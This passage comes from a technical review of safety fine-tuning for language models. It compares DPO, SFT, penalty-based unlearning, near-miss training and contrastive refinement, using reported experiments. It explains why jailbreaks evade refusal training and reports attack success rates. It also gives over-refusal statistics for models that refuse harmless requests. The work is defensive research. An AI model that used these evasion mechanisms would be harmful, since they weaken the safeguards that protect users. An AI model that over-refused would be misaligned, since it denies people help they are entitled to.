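where the second term is the inner product of H⁺ with itself. A higher score should mean more displacement. They tested this by ranking pairs from a public dataset and training models on groups of 512 with different scores. The groups' order by score exactly matched their order by displacement. In the lowest-scoring groups, the better answers became more likely. Ranking pairs by how many edits separate the two texts didn't predict displacement.

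For the refusal experiment, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which is fewer than 20 pairs. Refusal rates then rose above their original level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. So the filter works by discarding nearly all the data, most of which was of little use for teaching refusals. The researchers didn't check whether the models refused harmless requests more often.

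Another remedy keeps all the pairs and adds an ordinary SFT loss on the better answer:

DPO loss − λ log P(y⁺ | x)

The added term always pushes up the probability of the better answer, and λ sets how strongly. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering did. This is still evidence for correction, because a direct push toward the better answer prevented the drop even with badly chosen pairs.

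Some newer methods protect the better answer's probability in more specific ways. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probabilities collapse, lowering the probability of the whole answer. Its extra loss term keeps the better answer's probability about the same throughout DPO.

*ACPO* (2026) makes the updates unequal, so that training mostly lowers the worse answer's probability and keeps the better answer's fairly steady. It exaggerates the problem a little in its comparison with ordinary DPO, which used models that process images and text. Under DPO, the better answer's reward, β log(P/P₀), rose and then declined to about +2, while the worse answer's fell to −25. Because the better answer's reward was still positive, that answer remained more likely than in the reference model.

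Ren's remedy for the squeezing effect, which is strongest when the penalized answer is improbable, is to run SFT on both the preferred and the penalized answers before DPO. As the judge, ChatGPT preferred the new model's replies to those of a model trained in the ordinary way 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%.

For harmful requests, this would mean training a model to write theft instructions before penalizing it for them. The thesis acknowledges the danger and suggests safer versions, such as removing the sensitive details first or fine-tuning on a wide range of good answers. Training on-policy has the same benefit without the danger, because a model usually assigns high probability to the answers it produces.

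### Restricting where the probability can go

Another approach keeps the penalty but limits which tokens gain probability from it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply it to mathematics in *Anchored Policy Optimization*. They first gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of correct solutions to 1,000 problems and compared its predictions for the next token with the solutions. Its top choice matched the solution 83.84% of the time, and one of its top eight did 97.47% of the time. If penalties pushed all the probability to the top choice, the model would often lose a valid continuation.

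Their method changes only the updates for wrong answers. For each penalized token y, it takes the eight tokens that the original model found most likely at that position and removes y if it is among them. The remaining tokens form a set S. The update then reduces

1.05 × P(y) / P_old(y) − 0.1 × P(S) / P₀(S)

Here P_old is the model that wrote the answer, P₀ is the original model, and P(S) is the total probability of the tokens in S. The first term lowers the mistake's probability, and the second raises P(S).

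The table shows average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests. "Several attempts" means at least one of 16 or 256 attempts was right, depending on the test.

| Training | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.70% | 76.95% |
| GRPO | 48.68% | 76.56% |
| GRPO, held close to the original model by a KL term | 44.53% | 75.07% |
| Anchored Policy Optimization | 50.67% | 78.07% |

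Without the pull toward the set, the single-attempt score was 48.86%, so the pull accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. The KL term did worse because it penalizes every change to the original probabilities, including good ones. On two other models, the new method improved single-attempt scores by less than one point over GRPO. On Llama-3.2-3B, the several-attempts score fell from 55.11% before training to 43.82% with GRPO and 47.11% with the new method, so most of the loss remained.

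This remedy only works if the original model's likely tokens are good. For a model that usually complies with harmful requests, the likeliest alternatives to "Sure" probably include "Here" and "Certainly", which Fu and colleagues found at the start of compliant answers. Raising the probability of all eight would preserve the harmful behavior in different words. A developer could instead take the set from a model with a safety instruction, but the method would then teach a correction, much as OPSA does.

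### When a penalty alone is safe

A penalty alone works well when the next most likely answer is good. If the overview had started at 0.30 and the blunt refusal at 0.15, the same penalty would have raised the overview to 0.433. The mathematics experiments were close to this case, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most likely next token was usually right. Displacement, however, is especially harmful in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO tends to weaken mathematical reasoning, where few answers are correct and probability taken from a right answer will probably go to a wrong one.

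A developer can check for a good alternative before training by sampling many answers to the same request, discarding the bad ones and reading the most common of the rest. The check isn't conclusive, because changes to the shared representation can make answers that were rare at first more likely, as happened with "Yes" in the experiment with "No" and "Never". The developer therefore still needs to measure what the model writes during training.

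The penalty should also weaken once the mistake is rare, as it does in unlikelihood training and NPO. Otherwise, it can do damage even when there is little probability left to remove. Suppose that after later training, a model gives the blunt refusal a probability of 0.90, the overview 0.08 and the theft instructions 0.02. One gradient-ascent step of size 1 against the instructions cuts their probability to 0.003, but it also cuts the overview to 0.038 and raises the refusal to 0.959. That would be a good outcome for a request that deserves a refusal, such as one for bomb instructions. For the car-thief question, the step makes an already rare harmful answer rarer and more than halves the chance of the best answer.

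## Whether near misses teach more than obvious mistakes

A near miss is a wrong example that differs from a right one in only a few important ways. For the car-thief question, a near miss might be the safe overview with one extra sentence on how to defeat a particular car's immobilizer, while an obvious mistake would be a string of insults or a complete guide to stealing a car. Near misses seem to carry more information because they show which detail makes an answer wrong. But training on pairs of very similar good and bad answers can cause likelihood displacement.

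### How a program learned what an arch is

Winston (1970), in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, introduced the idea with a program that learned concepts from scenes of toy blocks. The program describes each scene as a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting or touching another. A teacher tells it whether the scene shows the concept. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, follow the program through four scenes:

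1. A brick lies across two upright blocks, and the teacher calls it an arch. The program stores the whole description, with no indication of which relations matter.
2. The two uprights touch, and the teacher says this is not an arch. The program adds a condition that the uprights must not touch.
3. The uprights don't support the top block, and this isn't an arch either. The program adds a condition that they must support it.
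4. A wedge replaces the brick on top, and the teacher calls this an arch. The program looks for the smallest class it knows that includes both bricks and wedges, which is "prism", and allows any prism on top.

Each near miss establishes one condition because it differs from the arch in only one kind of way. If a scene differed in five ways, any combination of them could be why it is not an arch, which leaves 31 possibilities. Good examples, such as the one with the wedge, broaden the concept instead of setting its limits.

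In a lecture on the program, Winston says it learns "something definite from every example", whereas neural networks learn a little from each of thousands of examples. However, the program relies on a teacher to pick the examples, and Minsky and Papert warn that a bad order could put it "irreparably off the track". It also needs built-in priorities, such as treating support and contact as more important than color. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* describes a later program that finds its own near misses among labeled examples. It outperformed a similar method that didn't use near misses on hand-drawn sketches and maps from a strategy game.

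A language model has no explicit list of relations that training could add a condition to. Each training step changes many parameters at once, including ones that good answers depend on. The arch program therefore explains why near misses could be informative, but experiments are needed to determine whether language models benefit from them.

### Wrong answers to science questions

*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) uses ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions. One question asks which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound. The right answer is table salt, and salt water is a tempting mistake.

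The researchers trained two versions of Mistral-7B, an open model. The first trained on questions with their right answers, and the second on questions with a wrong option picked at random. Both used ordinary SFT. To answer a test question, the combined system picks the option with the highest value of

log P₁(answer | question) − log P₂(answer | question)

where P₁ is the first model and P₂ the second. Suppose the first model gives salt water a probability of 0.35 and table salt 0.30, so that it would choose wrongly by itself. If the second model gives them 0.30 and 0.10, the ratios are 1.2 for salt water and 3.0 for table salt, and the system chooses correctly.

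Mistral-7B answered 60% of the test questions correctly before training and 66% after training on right answers alone. Adding the second model raised accuracy to 81%. Most of the gain came from a few hundred wrong answers. Increasing their number from 64 to 128 took only eight more training steps and added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one. The system did almost as well when the researchers used the untrained Mistral as the first model.

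Hamdan and Yuret argue that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't teach a model much science, so they must bring out knowledge it already has. The second model's results support this, because it came to give right answers a lower probability without seeing any during this training. The same explanation fits Zhu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, where penalties alone brought out an existing ability.

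To test whether near misses matter, the researchers trained the second model on three kinds of wrong answer: options from the same question, wrong options from other science questions, and text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano". The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped. But even the unrelated text raised accuracy to about 70%, providing about four of the 15 points that the second model added.

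One possible reason is that a model trained on unrelated answers learns to ignore the question. Its probabilities then mainly reflect how common a phrase is, so subtracting them removes the advantage that common phrases have over rare ones.

The experiment is weaker evidence about penalties than it appears, because neither model learns to avoid anything. The second model learns to produce wrong answers, and the system uses it only for comparison. This is closer to labeling, where a model learns both good and bad text and the developer marks which is which. Hamdan and Yuret note that the two-model system can't easily generate text, and suggest using it to evaluate answers. The experiment therefore supports training a grader on near misses, but doesn't show that penalizing near misses would improve a model's own answers.

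The second model may also have learned what test writers' wrong options look like. Test writers often base wrong options on the right one, as with salt water and table salt, and a model could learn this pattern without knowing any science. Wrong options from other questions came from the same kind of test but helped less, so a general style of wrong option can't explain the whole gain. But the model may still have learned how a wrong option typically relates to its own question. Training both models on the answers without the questions would help show how much of the gain comes from the options themselves.

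### Plausible but wrong mathematics

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) tested near misses in preference pairs, where training penalizes the worse answer. They thought ordinary wrong solutions to math problems are often too easy to recognize, so they trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions.

They did this by reversing GRPO's usual reward. A well-formatted solution with a wrong answer got 1 point, plus bonuses if a reward model rated it highly and a judge found its reasoning coherent. A solution with a right answer got only the bonus for coherence, and a badly formatted solution got −1. In one example, the reward model scored the resulting wrong solution 3.34, a correct solution 3.21, and an ordinary wrong solution −3.13. Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty reasoning, while the convincing ones more often applied a false fact or theorem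 within an otherwise coherent argument.

The researchers then used DPO to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The better answers were each model's own correct solutions, and the worse answers were either ordinary or plausible wrong ones. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests and two science tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
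|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 45.1% | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| Then DPO with ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4% | 32.3% | 27.4% |
| Then DPO with plausible wrong solutions | 45.6% | 37.4% | 28.3% |

These averages are higher than the published ones, which divide the sum of seven scores by eight. The abstract reports an average improvement of 2.03% over models trained with reinforcement learning, but the gains in the table are only 0.3 to 0.6 points. The 2.03 figure matches the published gap between the best Qwen2.5-7B model and one fine-tuned to imitate wrong solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain depends on a single science test, where the score rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. The model's average on the other six tests fell slightly.

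Plausible mistakes helped here mainly by avoiding the damage done by ordinary ones, which was over four points for Qwen2.5-3B. A second experiment isolates plausibility better. Di and colleagues applied DPO to Qwen2.5-7B without the earlier reinforcement learning, and its mathematics average rose from 33.3% to 34.5%. When they removed the reward model's bonus for convincing solutions and kept the rest of the method, the average was 32.3%, lower than before DPO.

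The same experiment shows how much training on near misses depends on correct labels. When the researchers stopped requiring the "wrong" solutions to be wrong, the mathematics average fell to 27.0%, presumably because DPO was now penalizing some correct solutions. In mathematics, a program can prevent this by checking the final answer. Labeling errors are harder to avoid for harmful requests, because graders are most likely to disagree about near misses.

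Plausible mistakes also differ somewhat from Winston's near misses. A separate model wrote the solutions containing them, so these may differ from the correct solutions in method, wording and length as well as in the error. The small revisions that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested are closer to Winston's idea because they leave most of the text unchanged.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

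A near miss can also be a request that resembles a harmful one but needs a very different answer. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what steps to take "to eliminate jobs at my company", which is worded similarly to the harmful request "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?"

The researchers attribute over-refusal to spillover between such requests. They measure this spillover by comparing the parameter changes that would alter the model's response to each request. Ordinary safety training didn't reduce it, so more refusal examples wouldn't teach the model to separate the two kinds of request.

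The proposed remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training. It uses 500 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, all without answers. A loss on one of the middle layers makes the model's internal representations more alike for requests in the same group and less alike for requests in different groups. The loss pushes the most similar pairs from different groups apart most strongly, so training concentrates on the near misses. Later layers stay fixed during this stage.

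The model then goes through ordinary safety training. For comparison, the researchers skipped the extra stage and added the look-alikes to the ordinary training data instead. The table shows how often each model refused harmless requests in OR-Bench, a test not used to train any of the models, and how often it responded safely to harmful requests.

| Model | Training | Harmless requests refused | Safe responses to harmful requests |
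|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Safety training only | 28% | 72% |
| | Look-alikes added as examples | 31% | 77% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 17% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety training only | 66% | 95% |
| | Look-alikes added as examples | 47% | 95% |
| | Contrastive refinement first | 29% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety training only | 41% | 93% |
| | Look-alikes added as examples | 41% | 91% |
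| | Contrastive refinement first | 15% | 91% |

Contrastive refinement greatly reduced over-refusal with little or no loss of safety. It also did better than adding the harmless look-alikes as examples, which suggests that contrasting them with harmful requests matters. It had some drawbacks for the two larger models. Another model preferred their replies to those of models with only safety training 46% of the time. Llama-3-8B also lost up to six points on tests of general knowledge.

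The method also reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but that result is less meaningful because the method's look-alikes came from that test. The harmful requests came from a different dataset and weren't matched to the look-alikes one by one, so the model could have learned to tell the two datasets apart by their style. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because results also improved on OR-Bench and three other unseen tests, but matched pairs would have been closer to Winston's method. The experiment also doesn't compare look-alikes with ordinary harmless requests in the contrastive stage, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from choosing near misses.

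### Comparisons and near-accidents in people

Research on people gives some support to learning by comparison. *Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 57 experiments and found that people who compared cases learned more than those who studied them in other ways or received traditional instruction, by an average of half a standard deviation. In one experiment it describes, four-year-olds saw either one or two hats with the made-up name "blicket". Those who saw two were more likely to apply the name to a sombrero than to an igloo, which resembled the hats in shape and color.

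This isn't direct evidence for near misses, because both hats were correct examples. Many of the comparisons in this research help people find what good cases have in common, and Alfieri and colleagues found that asking learners to look for similarities was associated with more learning. Comparing two arches in Winston's program also shows what correct examples share, while near misses teach the differences that matter. People may need both kinds of comparison, but an average over all 57 experiments can't show how much near misses add.

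Unlike Winston's near misses, near-accidents can make people worse at judging danger. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed or avoided failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people given information about near-accidents felt that the risk was lower and made riskier choices, although they didn't necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. In one of these experiments, the other group read the same text without the final paragraph about near-accidents (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008, supplement).

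How people respond to a near miss depends heavily on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions when they saw it as one that almost did. Leaders can influence this interpretation. Design World reports on a study of problems during unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, which found that the agency recognized near misses as near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects.

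Winston's teacher labels the near miss as not an arch, whereas a near-accident looks like a success unless someone points out the danger. A similar problem could arise when a grader judges only whether an answer is harmful as written. Suppose a model gives almost complete theft instructions but gets one essential step wrong. If the grader calls the answer harmless because the instructions wouldn't work, reinforcement learning could make such answers more likely, and later ones may get the step right. The comparison with people doesn't extend further, because the human effect depends on how risky a situation feels.

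### Why very similar pairs can still do harm

Most of the pairs of similar answers that Razin and colleagues used to train models weren't near misses, which partly explains why the training reduced refusals even if near misses are useful. Both answers in those pairs were refusals, so the difference between them had little to do with when to refuse. It was like showing Winston's program two arches and saying that one of them wasn't an arch.

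Real near misses can cause the same problem, however. Razin and colleagues' displacement score, H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², shows how. It is higher when more displacement is likely. Suppose H⁺ and H⁻, which represent the better and worse answers, have just two numbers each, the first for how much the answer discusses car theft and the second for how safe it is. If the safe overview is (10, 1), three possible worse answers have these scores:

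| Worse answer | Numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistake, mostly about something else | (2, −5) | −86 |
| Near miss with the same amount about car theft | (10, −1) | −2 |
| Near miss with slightly more about car theft | (11, −1) | 8 |

The last pair is dangerous because subtracting the worse answer from the better gives (−1, 2), so training pushes the model toward safer answers but also toward ones that say less about car theft. The overview says a lot about car theft, so the push away from the subject lowers its probability more than the push toward safety raises it. A near miss made by adding a harmful sentence to a good answer could easily have this flaw, because the extra sentence also makes the answer longer and more focused on the subject. Replacing a harmless sentence with a harmful one of similar length would keep the two answers better matched.

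A developer can also keep training from making the good answer less likely. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' small revisions worked much better with a loss that directly promotes the better answer than with DPO on one version of their test, although the difference was small on the other. Hamdan and Yuret trained one model on right answers and another on wrong ones, so the wrong answers couldn't make the right ones less likely in the first model. Di and colleagues used DPO, but another model wrote their wrong solutions, which may have kept the internal representations of the right and wrong answers further apart than a light edit would.

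Contrastive refinement suggests teaching the model to distinguish near misses before training it on how to respond. Lu and colleagues applied this method only to requests and followed it with SFT. If it also worked on answers, it would make H⁺ and H⁻ less alike and so reduce the risk of displacement when DPO begins. Using it on answers before DPO still needs to be tested.

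## How each method handles new requests, harmful and harmless

Corrections and penalties are hard to compare when each study uses its own models and data. Zhang et al. (2024, revised 2025) came closest to comparing the two methods directly on requests the models hadn't trained on.

### Adding a penalty to corrected answers

For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers collected a refusal with reasons from GPT-4o and a harmful answer from a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. SFT used only the refusals, DPO used each refusal paired with the harmful answer to the same request, and Safe Unlearning used the refusals together with the NPO penalty on the harmful answers. The researchers also trained every version on 1,000 ordinary conversations, and none of the training requests contained a jailbreak.

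The attack column in the table covers 100 other harmful requests, each combined with ten hand-written jailbreak prompts. The last column covers the harmless requests in XSTest.

| Model | Training | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Ordinary conversations only | 74.2% | 2.8% |
| | SFT on refusals | 27.3% | 5.6% |
| | DPO, weaker setting | 7.7% | 17.6% |
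| | DPO, stronger setting | 0.4% | 24.4% |
| | Refusals and a penalty | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary conversations only | 67.8% | 4.0% |
| | SFT on refusals | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| | DPO, weaker setting | 24.1% | 8.8% |
| | DPO, stronger setting | 0.2% | 35.6% |
| | Refusals and a penalty | 0.8% | 29.6% |

On Mistral, the penalty nearly eliminated successful attacks, and the model refused only four more of XSTest's 250 harmless requests than after SFT. On Llama, the penalty worked even better against attacks, but the model refused 63 more harmless requests.

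The researchers trained the penalized models on the same refusals as the SFT models, so the experiment tests the effect of adding a penalty to corrected answers. It doesn't show that penalties can replace corrected answers. When the researchers removed the refusals and kept the penalty, both models answered harmful requests with meaningless repetition. When they removed the ordinary conversations instead, Llama's score on MT-Bench fell from 6.78 to 3.23.

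The penalty's advantage has little to do with whether the requests were new. Under the same jailbreaks, the SFT models failed almost as often on the 100 requests they had trained on (23.2% for Mistral and 56.0% for Llama) as on the unseen ones. Both methods therefore carried over well from one harmful request to another, but SFT failed when a jailbreak changed the form of the request.

SFT may also have been too weak to test corrections fairly. After training on 100 refusals, Llama still complied with 17% of plainly worded unseen requests, compared with 25% for the version trained only on ordinary conversations. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, training on 1,000 refusals raised larger models' rate of safe responses above 90%, although over-refusal also rose. More refusals would probably have made Zhang and colleagues' SFT models safer and less helpful. The penalty may simply have pushed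 Llama harder toward refusal than SFT did. The Mistral result is more convincing because the two versions had similar over-refusal rates.

Another method's results suggest that Llama could have resisted attacks without refusing so many harmless requests. Circuit Breaker, which disrupts the model's internal representation of harmful answers, allowed 3.9% of attacks to succeed and refused 5.2% of the harmless requests. However, it led to nonsense answers more often than Safe Unlearning did.

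The penalty also helped at other model sizes. On Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, 22.7% to 40.1% of the hand-written attacks succeeded after SFT, and at most 0.6% succeeded after Safe Unlearning. The researchers didn't report over-refusal for these models.

### Why the penalty spread to other harmful answers

Jailbreaks change a request much more than they change the answer. Zhang and colleagues plotted Llama's internal representations and found that disguised requests clustered separately from plain ones, while harmful answers to many different requests lay close together. A model that learns to refuse certain requests may therefore fail to recognize them in disguise, but a penalty on harmful answers still applies because those answers stay much the same.

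Harmful answers to different requests also share phrases and steps. After the penalty, Llama became much less likely to open with phrases such as "Here are some ways" when a request was harmful, even if it hadn't trained on that request, but it could still use them elsewhere. For one harmful request it hadn't trained on, the probability of the word "Here" fell from 0.230 to almost zero. For a harmless question about business etiquette in Japan, it fell only from 0.934 to 0.928.

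The researchers also checked whether the penalty removed harmless knowledge about the same subjects. They had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions related to the penalized answers, such as how cash machines work and protect against fraud. Llama gave detailed, useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. Llama's refusal rate was 29.6% on XSTest, which uses wording that sounds harmful. The penalty seems to have made Llama wary of alarming phrases more than of sensitive subjects.

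The effect was weaker when harmful answers had less in common. Instructions for building a particular weapon mostly repeat the same steps, but two articles denying a historical atrocity can use entirely different arguments, so a penalty on one article does little to prevent the other. Zhang and colleagues also attacked the penalized Llama with 240 requests from 16 risk categories. Many failures involved subtle harms, such as biased judgments about people, or requests whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. The car-thief question is a request of this second kind, so these results offer little reason to expect a penalized model to handle it well.

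### What the methods change inside a model

In an earlier study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked for differences between the methods in a model's internal activations. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with something to perform it on. The combination determined whether the input was unsafe, much as a request to design a bicycle is harmless but a request to design a bomb is not.

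The researchers compared SFT, DPO and unlearning. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, their version of unlearning promoted the good answer as well as penalizing the bad one. If W is a layer's original weights and ΔW is the change from safety training, the layer's output for an input a is

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

The second term was close to zero for safe inputs and much larger for unsafe ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that the original weights hardly used, so the activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters. All three methods had this effect, and the clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT.

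Jain and colleagues then multiplied ΔW by a number greater than one, without further training. This made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. The change from SFT was apparently useful but too small, which supports the suspicion that Zhang and colleagues' SFT models needed more refusal training.

Successful attacks produced activations similar to those of safe inputs, so ΔW barely affected them. Stronger training didn't solve this, and even against DPO, simulated jailbreaks succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the jailbreak. Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed similar clusters, but those experiments only compared pretrained models with the released chat versions, so the evidence for differences between methods comes from the artificial language.

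*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, starting from pretrained models with no earlier safety training. The first version trained on plain refusals with SFT. The second trained on refusals preceded by reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about why a request was safe or harmful. Both used 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 ordinary ones. The third used ORPO, a preference method that both corrects and penalizes, because its loss combines SFT on the better answer with a term that makes that answer more likely relative to the worse one.

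The table shows attack success rates on two collections of disguised harmful requests, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, and the refusal rate for harmless requests in XSTest.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain refusals | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoned refusals | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
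| Gemma-2-9B | Plain refusals | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoned refusals | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain refusals | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoned refusals | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Plain refusals did worst in almost every comparison. Adding reasons to the refusals reduced over-refusal in all three models and greatly improved resistance to StrongREJECT in two of them. This is some of the better evidence that explanations help a model learn where a boundary lies. Adding reasons made much less difference on WildJailbreak, where ORPO was far more effective.

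SFT caused the most over-refusal in this study, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it caused less than DPO or the added penalty. The SFT models in this study trained on thousands of safety examples instead of 100, and they had no earlier training in when to help. Refusal training can therefore cause high over-refusal even without penalties.

The comparison between ORPO and the other methods isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and Nguyen and colleagues built a separate dataset of 11,179 requests for it. They also identified over-refusals by searching for stock phrases. Some of the results are unstable. When they ran the same ORPO version of Gemma twice, its decision changed on 18 of 256 harmless requests. Plain refusals had one advantage on a 200-question sample from MMLU, where Llama answered 35.5% correctly after training on plain refusals, 31.5% after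 reasoned ones and 28.5% after ORPO.

In each model, the researchers measured a "refusal direction", the average difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests. The directions for plain refusals and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction for reasoned refusals. In Llama and Qwen, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after plain refusals or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after reasoned refusals. The researchers conclude that reasons produce a different mechanism for refusing. A simpler possible explanation is that a model that reasons first doesn't have to decide whether to refuse as soon as it has read the request.

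When Nguyen and colleagues adjusted these directions to make the ORPO version of Gemma refuse less, over-refusal fell from about 31% to 20%, and successful attacks rose only slightly. Part of ORPO's over-refusal may therefore be correctable without retraining. The same kind of adjustment damaged Llama's general ability, so it doesn't suit every model.

### How refusal training spreads to harmless requests

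A model that trains only on refusals can reduce its loss by refusing everything. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, observed this in five models that can write Arabic. They tested each model on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless requests. Three models refused more than 80% of the harmless requests within 10 training steps, and the other two did so by step 30.

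A test with only harmful requests would have missed the problem. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a similar case, in which models fine-tuned on about 700 refusals passed safety tests that used only harmful requests but were unusable in practice.

Mixing helpful answers into the training data prevented the collapse. Zbib and colleagues trained each model on several mixtures and, among the versions that refused at least 90% of harmful requests, looked for the one that refused the fewest harmless ones. They then applied DPO to that version. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful requests the model refused, followed by the share of harmless ones.

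| Model | Before training | After mixed SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2% / 19.4% | 92.3% / 16.5% | 88.1% / 16.3% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 74.7% / 28.8% | 90.0% / 14.0% | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% / 10.6% | 92.8% / 22.0% | 96.2% / 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.1% / 9.5% | 92.8% / 22.6% | 86.1% / 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% / 8.3% | 92.4% / 18.6% | 89.5% / 13.7% |

ALLaM and Fanar, two models designed for Arabic, improved on both measures after mixed SFT. The other three refused more harmful requests but also at least twice as many harmless ones. The best mixture depended on the model. When 95% of the examples were helpful answers, ALLaM still refused over 92% of harmful requests, but Fanar refused only 79.0%.

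DPO made ALLaM and both Qwen models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, and made Llama refuse more of both. The training pairs for harmless requests ranked a helpful answer above a refusal, so Llama's extra refusals of these requests went against its training data. These results are a reason to doubt Lemofouet and colleagues' conclusion, based on their Hausa experiment, that DPO generally teaches a model when to refuse.

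Zbib and colleagues chose the mixtures using the same requests that appear in the table, which makes the SFT figures slightly optimistic, although repeated runs gave similar results. They also counted refusals rather than harmful answers. In a sample of answers checked by people, 44 replies to harmful requests weren't effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, and the rest were confused, safely redirected the user, or mixed a refusal with other content.

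The harmful training examples were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the training carried over only partly to Arabizi, the informal way many people write Arabic in Latin letters. All five models refused more harmful Arabizi requests after mixed SFT, but none reached 90%. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate rose from 22.9% to 34.8%. Llama's reached 88.6%, but it also refused 57.1% of the harmless Arabizi requests. The exact rates are uncertain because the automatic judge was less accurate on Arabizi and a program had converted the test requests from standard Arabic.

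*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* explains in more detail how refusals spread. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts. For example, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and refusal training teaches the model to associate both the fraud and these harmless phrases with refusing.

Researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each harmful training request. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally. A Llama-3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When the training also included ordinary requests, it still refused 71.4%. The rate dropped to 45.4% for looser paraphrases that left out details such as the filing cabinet, so the model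 refused less often when requests were less similar to its training data.

The proposed remedy trains the model on the harmless versions, paired with helpful answers. The table compares 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Both versions of Llama were also trained on the same refusals.

| Test | Before training | With ordinary examples | With matched examples |
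|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A small number of well-chosen harmless examples did much more than a large general collection, though the ordinary examples may have performed unusually badly here. The model refused nearly all math problems even after training on 22,000 ordinary requests, so the refusals probably had far too much weight in its training. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, which used a similar number of ordinary examples, Llama-3-8B refused only 41% of OR-Bench requests.

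Matched examples didn't solve the problem either. The model still refused over three times as many harmless look-alikes as it had before safety training. Lu and colleagues' contrastive refinement addresses this over-refusal by separating harmful requests from look-alikes before refusal training.

Rewards may also help because they apply to the model's own answers. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning that started harmful and then turned back to a safe answer. It over-refused and generalized less well, especially to jailbreaks, than a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same requests. Other models had written the fine-tuning examples, so the examples' unfamiliar style may explain some of the difference.

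### Grading the harm and rewarding safe help

The examples above teach a model to answer harmless requests and refuse harmful ones. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues described in August 2025, adds partial help as a third option.

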